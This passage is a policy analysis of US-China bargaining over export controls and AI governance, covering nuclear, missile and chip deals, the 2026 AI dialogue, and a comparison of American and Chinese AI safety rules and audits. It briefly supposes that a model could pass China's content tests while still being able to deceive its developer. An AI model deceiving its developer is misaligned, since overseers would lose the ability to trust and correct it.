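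Four months later, a journalist asked whether China had submitted any lists. The State Department answered in *U.S.-China Missile Agreement Implementation* (2001) that the key would be whether China fully implemented its commitments.

On 1 September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying missile components or materials to Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the sanctions had the effect of denying licences for satellite exports, so China lost the main benefit of the exchange after just over nine months. China Daily's *Pakistan denies transfer of missile technology from China* (2001) reported that Pakistan denied receiving anything that broke China's commitments and said China had denied it too.

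China published its missile export regulations and control list in August 2002, 21 months after promising them. Their stated purpose, in Article 1 of the State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2002), was to strengthen export control and protect state security and the public interest. Publication fulfilled China's promise on paper, but it did not restore the benefit because the sanctions on the metallurgical company had another year to run.

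In September 2003 the United States sanctioned Norinco, a large Chinese defence company, and barred satellite exports to China for two more years. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reports that the United States also waived for one year a ban on other Chinese imports that could have affected $12 billion of trade. Washington was willing to withdraw trade benefits when this lost a few satellite companies business, but not when it would have hurt American importers on a large scale.

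The results resemble those of the nuclear exchange. An American official said in 2012 that China no longer sold complete missile systems of the kind it had exported in earlier decades, and that its government had not ordered the remaining transfers. The official also described a "substantial problem" with Chinese suppliers to programmes in countries such as Iran and North Korea. The United States was still sanctioning Chinese companies over missile technology in 2024.

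### Allies and third countries

Governments have also pressed allies to control their companies, with much larger markets at stake. The best-known case began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The machines could make quieter propellers, so the submarines would be harder to find. Exporting them broke the rules of CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western governments' controls on sales to communist countries.

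CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War, had no treaty or inspectors, and each member enforced the rules through its own law. Exporters obtained Japan's permission to sell Toshiba Machine's milling machines to the Soviet Union by describing them as simpler models. When an employee of a trading company reported the sale in 1985, Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial.

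The affair became public in 1987. In June the US Senate voted by 92 to 5 to ban imports from both corporate groups, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. By September Japan had amended its foreign trade law to raise the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five. Norway also tightened its law.

Congress punished the companies anyway, though less severely than the Senate had proposed. A trade act of August 1988 barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period. The threat to Toshiba's American sales clearly helped produce the Japanese law. But Japan had already accepted the aim of the controls and depended on the United States for its defence, so the case is weak evidence of how a rival would react.

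The United States also rewarded countries outside CoCom for controlling exports. Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, as Congress amended it in 1985, directed officials to negotiate export controls with them. If a country agreed to restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's, American exporters could ship to it on the same licensing terms as to a member. Switzerland, Finland and Austria were among those that eventually qualified.

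These countries wanted American computers and electronics, and Washington could refuse licences to a country that let goods leak to the Soviet bloc, so they had reason to control re-exports. The words "in practice" meant that a government could not earn the benefit by copying a list into its law if its customs officers ignored the list.

As the Cold War ended, CoCom made a similar offer to its former adversaries. In 1992 it took Hungary off its list of restricted destinations after Hungary set up its own export controls. By then Hungary had left the Soviet bloc and wanted to join Western institutions, so it gained much more from the controls than easier access to technology.

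### Inspected chemical plants and the Australia Group

A dispute over chemicals shows what can happen when the benefit is vague. In its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies. In 1985 Australia brought together exporting countries to coordinate their licensing of such materials. These countries formed the Australia Group, which has no treaty. Its members agree on common lists, but each government decides whether to allow a sale.

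The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, added inspections. Member states must declare certain chemical plants, including privately owned ones, and let international inspectors visit them. In return, Article XI bars members from keeping restrictions on one another that are incompatible with the Convention and impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Members must also review their trade rules to make them consistent with the Convention.

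The Australia Group had encouraged hopes that export controls would be eased further. In August 1992, while governments were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia declared on the Group's behalf that its members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for states that fully complied with the Convention.

Iran, India, Pakistan and others later argued that this promise should now be kept. Their chemical companies accepted declarations and inspections, yet Australia Group members still required licences for exports to them and sometimes refused to grant them. They asked why a smaller group of states should be free to treat a plant's owners as suspects if inspections could show that the plant was peaceful, and some called for the Group to dissolve.

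The Group replied that the Convention also forbids its members to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. The Group's governments kept that promise by licensing exports. They said they refused few applications and that controls on materials for weapons did not impede legitimate trade. They could also point out that inspectors visit only some plants, and that a state might declare one factory and hide another.

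The treaty's wording partly supports each side. Article XI bans only restrictions that are incompatible with the Convention, and the Convention has no body that routinely decides which ones are. Under the 1992 statement, each Group member could decide for itself whether a buyer's government fully complied. The US Senate made concessions even harder in April 1997 by refusing to consent to ratification until the president certified that the Convention did not require the United States to weaken its Australia Group controls.

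Critics of the Australia Group accepted inspection of their industries but got little of the relief from export controls they had expected. India, which had criticised the Group for years, took another route by bringing its export lists into line with the Group's and joining in January 2018.

### What made the exchanges work

China needed a text it could copy when it wrote its export controls. In 1997 it had the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, which American officials could also use to check what China wrote. China's later promise to control missile exports referred only to other countries' practices, and China took 21 months to publish its rules. If Washington offered to relax its controls on AI chips in return for audits of Chinese developers, it would first have to say what the audits must examine and what powers the auditors must have.

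Deadlines seem to have mattered at least as much. The nuclear agreement went unused for a decade while no president was trying to certify China. China issued its main regulations in September 1997, the month before the Washington summit. Its dual-use nuclear rules followed in June 1998, when Clinton visited, and its missile rules in August 2002, during preparations for another summit that October. Negotiators on both sides had a reason to finish before their leaders met. The Australia Group set no date for removing its controls, and its critics were still waiting for their removal decades later.

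The government granting the benefit also had to be able to withdraw it without unacceptable harm to itself. The United States could do this with satellite licences, and did so twice. The withdrawals did not stop private Chinese firms from selling missile parts, perhaps because a small exporter had little to lose when a satellite launch was cancelled. A sanction aimed at the exporter itself might have more effect, but only if the exporter does business with the country imposing it.

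China's August 2026 demand includes neither a model text nor a date. The only benefit it offers is substantive talks, which Beijing could withdraw with little loss to itself.

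## US-China AI bargaining from 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 the United States eased technology restrictions on China in exchange for supplies of rare-earth metals. In September 2026, less than four weeks after the Chinese essay set its condition, the two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Congress had not passed an AI audit law in the meantime, so they agreed to the talks without the proof that the essay had demanded.

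### Chips and rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of car motors, wind turbines and guided missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. That month Washington told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay within earlier American limits. In May Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China.

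Both governments relaxed these measures over the summer. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July Nvidia announced that Washington would license sales of its H20 chip to China after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the United States had agreed to this as part of the trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia later agreed to pay the American government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

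Chinese regulators soon made the concession less valuable. They summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied, and then discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. In October China announced export controls that covered foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, each government suspended its new rule for a year. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the other terms. China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, buy American soybeans and drop its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage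 points. The listed terms do not include sales of advanced AI chips or any obligation on AI developers.

Trump approved sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, more than five weeks after the Busan meeting. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule required independent testing of the chips' performance and required buyers to have procedures against unauthorised use. A Chinese developer could meet both requirements without letting anyone examine its models.

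These public terms therefore provide no evidence that the US ever made lab oversight a condition of a chip licence. A private promise of oversight is possible because individual licences are confidential. But the administration advertised its 25% share of H200 sales, so it would have had little reason to hide a safety concession.

The H200 may no longer be worth much in a trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders while China tried to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. In the earlier example, Beijing gained 12 units from chip sales and lost 6 from audits. If the H200 is the only chip on offer and Chinese companies order few of them, the gain could easily fall below 6, and Beijing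 would refuse the exchange.

China kept its own leverage through its mineral controls. The White House had said the general licences of 2025 removed these controls in practice, but in September 2026 the two sides were still working on American complaints about rare earth shortages, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Negotiators extended the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months, so either government could threaten to bring back its controls fairly soon.

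On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the measures as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Companies that could not buy these chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

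Trump went further on 20 November, saying he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he conceded that the Chinese would then make their own (NPR, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, KJZZ, 2026).

Some people in Washington have another reason not to trade chips for oversight. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, writes that people there repeatedly told her during a visit that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing its own developers. If they are right, selling chips to China in exchange for audits there would make oversight harder to accept in the United States. Her conversations do not show how many officials think this way.

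### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

While chips were being traded, the Commerce Department also used an export control to regulate an American developer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the sequence. On 2 June an executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly reduced the period from 90 days. On 12 June the department barred everyone except American nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of concern about what the models could do.

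The ban covered foreigners working for American companies, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It also covered specialists at partner organisations abroad who used Anthropic's models to defend computer systems. A day later Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans, probably because it had no quick way to check users' nationality.

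On 26 June Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected large American companies and agencies. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the directive in a letter to the company, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day.

For 18 days, an export control worked much like a domestic licensing system, with officials deciding whether Anthropic could release a model and to whom. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House saw a shift towards "ad hoc government control" by an administration that generally favoured deregulation. It also objected that restrictions imposed just before release do nothing to slow the development of more powerful models.

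The directive would be poor evidence that safety rules apply equally to American companies. It treated users differently by nationality, and when officials first relaxed it, only American organisations regained access. A rival also could not rely on a rule that a single letter ended in less than three weeks. The Chinese writer set the condition two months after the directive ended, so evidently the directive had not persuaded them.

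Access to models such as Mythos could become something to bargain over, as chips already were. The European Union's experience suggests that a promise of access would need the American government's backing. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the Union access to Mythos, but the directive revoked it within days.

### The distillation dispute

The United States and China were still arguing over distillation when the essay appeared. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting knowledge from American models "at an industrial scale". The agencies said which American systems each company had distilled and why.

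China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, as reported in *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (Bloomberg, via The Business Times, 2026). The ministry called the accusation groundless, said distillation was a "common practice" among developers everywhere, and suggested that American companies might be distilling Chinese models too. It offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, citing the two leaders' earlier agreement to hold them. It also said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese AI companies.

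The two governments disagreed over the line that the Chinese writer wanted them to draw together. American security agencies treated distillation as a threat, while China's trade ministry treated it as ordinary competition. Outsiders have trouble telling distillation from ordinary use, because a company that distils a model sends it questions and collects the answers, much as a paying customer does. The scale and pattern of the questions can reveal distillation, but the developer holds those records.

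The ministry's terms were also much easier for Washington to meet than the writer's, because the United States only had to refrain from new sanctions. The ministry accused Washington of "double standards", which is close to the writer's complaint, but it did not make American regulation a condition for talks.

A Chinese academic had made a similar request on 31 August, the day after the essay appeared. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, wrote an article for *Foreign Policy* that her centre republished as *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). She said the talks would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. She did not ask the United States to regulate first. She also noted that Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda, leaving the American side to shape most of the topics.

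Xiao proposed that the two governments compare how they test models before release and how they report accidents. She suggested starting with designated emergency contacts in each government. She does not speak for Beijing, but what the two governments agreed in the following weeks was much closer to her proposals than to the essay.

### The September talks and summit

On Sunday 20 September the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, is mostly about trade and mentions in one sentence that the two sides discussed AI. Greer said that export controls were not on the AI agenda.

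Leaving chips out of the AI talks was a change from the official talks in Geneva in 2024, where China had mainly discussed American restrictions. Beijing may have lost little, because the same negotiators were discussing trade that day and could raise chips there. But nobody in the AI talks could then offer chips in return for oversight.

Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's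 *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes both.

The two sides differed mainly over what to call the technology. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", a term that usually means a machine far more capable than people, because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and China kept using "artificial intelligence".

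Neither government said what would count as an incident or what one side would have to tell the other. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, it was unclear from the September announcements whether Washington would have to report it, how soon, or whether the developer would have to hand over its records. If Washington had to disclose those records, it would need a way to get them from the company, so a working channel might eventually require a little of the lab oversight that the Chinese writer had demanded.

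Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that on 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position on AI cooperation. The reporter said that China had long favoured multilateral cooperation and a broad approach that included ethics, while the United States preferred a narrower focus on safety and warnings, and that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea.

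Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington through the new dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he called those talks an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. He did not ask the United States to regulate its companies first, although the question gave him an easy chance to.

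He also connected the dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a formula the two leaders had just adopted. In Xinhua's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, explained that reciprocity means the two countries are equally sovereign and should address each other's concerns on equal terms. A Chinese negotiator could use this principle to demand that any rule for Chinese developers also bind American ones, which would make the rule a reciprocal commitment rather than a precondition.

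Trump described the private conversation less warmly. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead. He also said both that the two sides had discussed the technology at length and that they had not spent much time on it. The Chinese may have asked for limits on American developers, or Trump may have been restating his own view of their motives.

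### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release. This was the subject closest to lab oversight. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Reuters reported the speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

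Exchanging practices could be useful even without any new law. For example, testers could compare how they check whether a model will help someone write malware, and each government could adopt a better method. But neither country would have to require the tests or publish the results. Chinese officials also wouldn't learn from the exchange whether Anthropic or OpenAI had followed the practices the Americans described.

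Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their agenda also included farm exports and Iran. In its readout, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. It did not mention the chip restrictions of three days earlier.

The Americans claimed more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. That goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But no written statement issued after the meeting mentions the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also did not define "involved". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would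 have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would restrict or when negotiations would take place. Earlier that week in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he meant a bargain between the two governments with no international body, but he did not explain.

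The two governments described their three meetings in noticeably different terms.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Work on an incident channel; export controls off the AI agenda | One sentence saying that the two teams discussed AI |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September | A Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange by November; an incident channel; a shared name for the technology | A dialogue on AI, with the next round in November; an incident channel; respect for the American name |
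| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in major military operations; "joint guardrails" | More coordination on safety risks; AI to stay under human control |

The dialogue and the incident channel are the only points both governments have confirmed in writing. The claims about military operations and guardrails come from what Bessent and Trump told journalists. If Xi had agreed to joint guardrails in any detail, Beijing would have had an obvious reason to publicise them, because the Chinese writer had asked for a jointly drawn safety line. Beijing's general language suggests that the leaders agreed on an aim and left the rules for later.

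It is unclear how many rounds the dialogue has had. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, treated the September talks as the first, and both governments called the November talks the next round. Other coverage described the November talks as the opening round. According to the Korea Times, the White House was probably referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the November round may have been part of a single hour that also had to cover trade and Iran.

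### Why the talks went ahead

Beijing agreed to talk although the United States had not met the essay's condition, and there are four obvious explanations. The condition may never have been official policy, or Beijing may have adopted it and later dropped it. Beijing may also have decided that Washington had met it, or made it a subject for the talks.

The public evidence best fits a condition that was never official. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so adding a precondition in August would have broken Xi's own promise. The Commerce Ministry cited that agreement when it offered talks ten days after the essay appeared. The complaint about double standards appeared in an official statement, but the demand that Washington regulate first was not in the Commerce Ministry's offer, Xinhua's announcement or Guo's answer.

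If officials had privately adopted a condition and then dropped it, events could look much the same from outside. They would have had to drop it very quickly, since the ministry offered talks within ten days, whereas Nixon held to his condition for about five months. Beijing may also have used the essay to see whether Washington would react, an explanation somewhere between the other two. Records of what Chinese negotiators said in New York could settle the question, but neither government has published any.

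Beijing had good reasons not to insist on domestic regulation as a precondition. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Chinese leaders wanted to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that in 2024 China seemed to treat AI talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks. A government with those aims would lose something by refusing talks, so its threat to refuse them would not be credible.

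The events of November support this. The United States imposed new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which Xiao had advised against. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi still went to the airport to welcome Trump. China did not cancel the meeting over restrictions that directly harmed its companies, so it was unlikely to refuse one because American companies lacked an audit law.

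There is little evidence that Beijing treated the condition as met. The order for voluntary testing and the directive against Anthropic both came before the essay, but its writer evidently did not count them. The voluntary White House accord with AI companies came on 29 September, after the two governments had announced their dialogue. Trump was also publicly rejecting guardrails in the week of the summit. Nothing Chinese officials said in public suggests that they considered Washington's growing control over its developers enough, though they could have decided so privately.

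The condition did become an agenda item, but only in part. Bessent expected to discuss testing before release, and joint guardrails would at least resemble the line the Chinese writer wanted both countries to draw. But the writer's more specific demands, an investigation of American companies and a third-party audit, do not appear in either government's account of the talks. Washington also had its own reasons for discussing tests, since Bessent wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-state groups, so the subject could have reached the agenda without the essay.

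The talks may also have been too limited to test the condition. The writer asked for proof only before "substantive" talks about rules. So far the two governments have agreed to exchange views and warn each other of accidents, neither of which requires a rule for developers. A Chinese official could therefore accept everything announced between September and November and still raise the condition when Washington proposed limits on Chinese models.

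Joint guardrails would be such limits if the two governments ever negotiated them. As of early December, their next chance to negotiate was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump expected Xi to attend. Officers from the two countries had met for military talks in Washington and Shanghai in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), but progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

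The trade truce, which covered tariffs and rare earths, was due to expire on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit. Negotiators had announced no such deadline for AI guardrails.

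## How compliance with the condition could be shown

If Beijing raised the Chinese writer's condition in talks on joint guardrails, both sides would need a way to tell whether American law satisfied it. The writer wanted proof that safety rules are equally effective for American companies, while Bloomberg's version requires that the same rules apply to them. Whether American law met that version would depend on whether the two sides took "the same" to mean identical text, the same duties or the same effect.

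### Three meanings of "the same rules"

Compliance is easiest to check if the rules must have identical text, as American officials found in 1997 when they compared China's nuclear export list with the published list it was based on. But governments have no agreed list of AI safety rules to copy, and they could not simply copy each other's laws. China's rules require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values", and the First Amendment would almost certainly stop Congress from imposing that on American developers. If "the same" rules must have identical text, neither country meets the condition now or could meet it later.

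Under a looser reading of the condition, both countries must impose the same duties, such as testing models before release, reporting accidents and giving auditors access, but the wording of their laws can differ. Whether they meet the condition then depends on the duty and the date. No American law yet requires developers to hire an independent safety auditor, but an Illinois law will from January 2028.

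The loosest reading of the condition requires equivalence, a finding that different rules achieve the same level of protection. The United States might rely on published reports, lawsuits and whistleblowers, and China on officials who can demand a company's records and shut down its service. If both methods were equally good at preventing public access to a model that could help make a biological weapon, they would be equivalent even though few of the developers' duties matched. But catastrophes are rare, so several years without one would not show that either method worked. Nobody yet knows whether the United States meets the condition on this reading.

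### American rules in December 2026

The federal government mostly asks developers to cooperate. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance.

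Even if every American developer took part, Beijing would learn little. The tests are secret, and the framework was also secret in September, when a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to what the Chinese writer wanted, though it is voluntary too (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems. But the companies did not agree on a common auditor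 or testing method, so one company's audit could be much shallower than another's.

The binding rules come from three states. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits do not start until 1 January 2028.

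*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

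Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with secrets removed, within 30 days of receiving it.

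The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Because each company's framework sets its own risk thresholds, two companies could pass with very different ideas of what is too dangerous to release. A Chinese negotiator could fairly object that such an audit shows only that a company obeys rules it largely wrote itself.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill as introduced, large developers would need an annual compliance audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a verification body licensed by the Commerce Department. That body would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the company's safeguards. The commerce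 secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the United States could meet even Bloomberg's strict version of the condition, but the bill's future is uncertain. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, outlined a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Crowell & Moring's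 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists rival proposals ranging from compulsory shutdown switches to a ban on releasing superintelligence. Early in December the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

American negotiators would therefore have to point to state laws, as some American participants in unofficial talks already do. Those laws bind the companies Beijing cares about, but the Trump administration opposes them. A federal official who offered the Illinois audits as proof would be citing a law that his own government would like to remove. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that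 federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these actions is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that they cannot cancel state law. Colorado nonetheless replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

### Chinese rules

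China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of 2024 the administration had registered 302 generative AI services. Officials can also inspect a provider, which must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

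A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The provider can run these tests itself or hire someone else to run them. The 31 risks on the committee's list mostly concern forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and unfair business practices, so a model could pass and still be able to write an attack on a power grid's software or deceive its developer.

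The AI Safety Governance Framework does address dangers of that kind. Its second version, from September 2025, warned that people could lose control of AI and that criminals could use it to make biological or chemical weapons. But the framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

Trial measures in force in China since December 2023 require ethics reviews for some AI research. They are binding and apply before a product exists, so Chinese oversight of AI development is not entirely voluntary. But a committee within the organisation doing the research usually conducts the review, which means it is usually not an independent audit.

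The table marks each country's main rules as binding or voluntary.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Voluntary: federal access for up to 30 days. Binding: reporting the company's own risk assessments, in California now, New York from 2027 and fully in Illinois from 2028 | Binding: security assessment of public services, mainly for content. Voluntary: tests for catastrophic capabilities |
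| Disclosure | Binding: published frameworks, model reports and incident reports, on the same state timetable | Binding: filing with the regulator and labels on AI-made content. Voluntary: public safety reports |
| Third-party audit | Binding: Illinois from 1 January 2028. Voluntary: elsewhere, including under the White House accord | Voluntary for model safety |
| Oversight of training and internal use | Binding: summaries of risks from internal use, in California now and Illinois from 2027. Voluntary: monitoring during training | Binding: lawful training data for public services, and ethics review of some research. Voluntary: safety checks on internal use |
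| Penalties | Binding: state fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Voluntary, with no penalties: the June order's framework and the accord | Binding: orders to correct, suspension of service, and fines under other laws. Voluntary, with no penalties: Framework 3.0 |

### Whether China would meet its own condition

If Washington made the essay's demands of Beijing in return, China could show that national rules bind its companies before they launch a public service, something the United States cannot show. China would also have a fair answer to the complaint about hidden identification of users that led to the essay's question. Its privacy law requires companies to tell people what data they collect and why. Since May 2025, companies that handle the personal data of more than ten million people have had to audit their compliance at least every two years.

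But those companies can usually audit themselves, and the audits cover personal data rather than what a model can do. No Chinese law requires an independent safety audit of a frontier developer. China would therefore fail to meet the third-party audit requirement that the essay proposes for the United States, and would have no binding tests for the capabilities that both governments say they fear most. Neither country currently meets Bloomberg's version of the condition, which includes audit rules.

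American state laws are stronger on publishing safety information, while Chinese national rules are stronger on government control before release. A negotiator on either side could propose as the test only the duties on which their own country does better, so the two governments would have to agree on a list of duties before comparing laws.

### The dispute over Chinese audit firms

In an earlier dispute with China over audit inspections, the United States had a written test of compliance and a body to apply it. Under a 2002 law, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Beijing kept PCAOB inspectors from examining audit files in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and sovereignty. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth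 about $300 million. Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required American markets to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row, later cut to two.

In August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The protocol let the board choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting Chinese officials, interview the auditors, and see their complete files. Inspectors could view some sensitive information but not take it away, and Illinois later allowed AI developers to impose a similar restriction.

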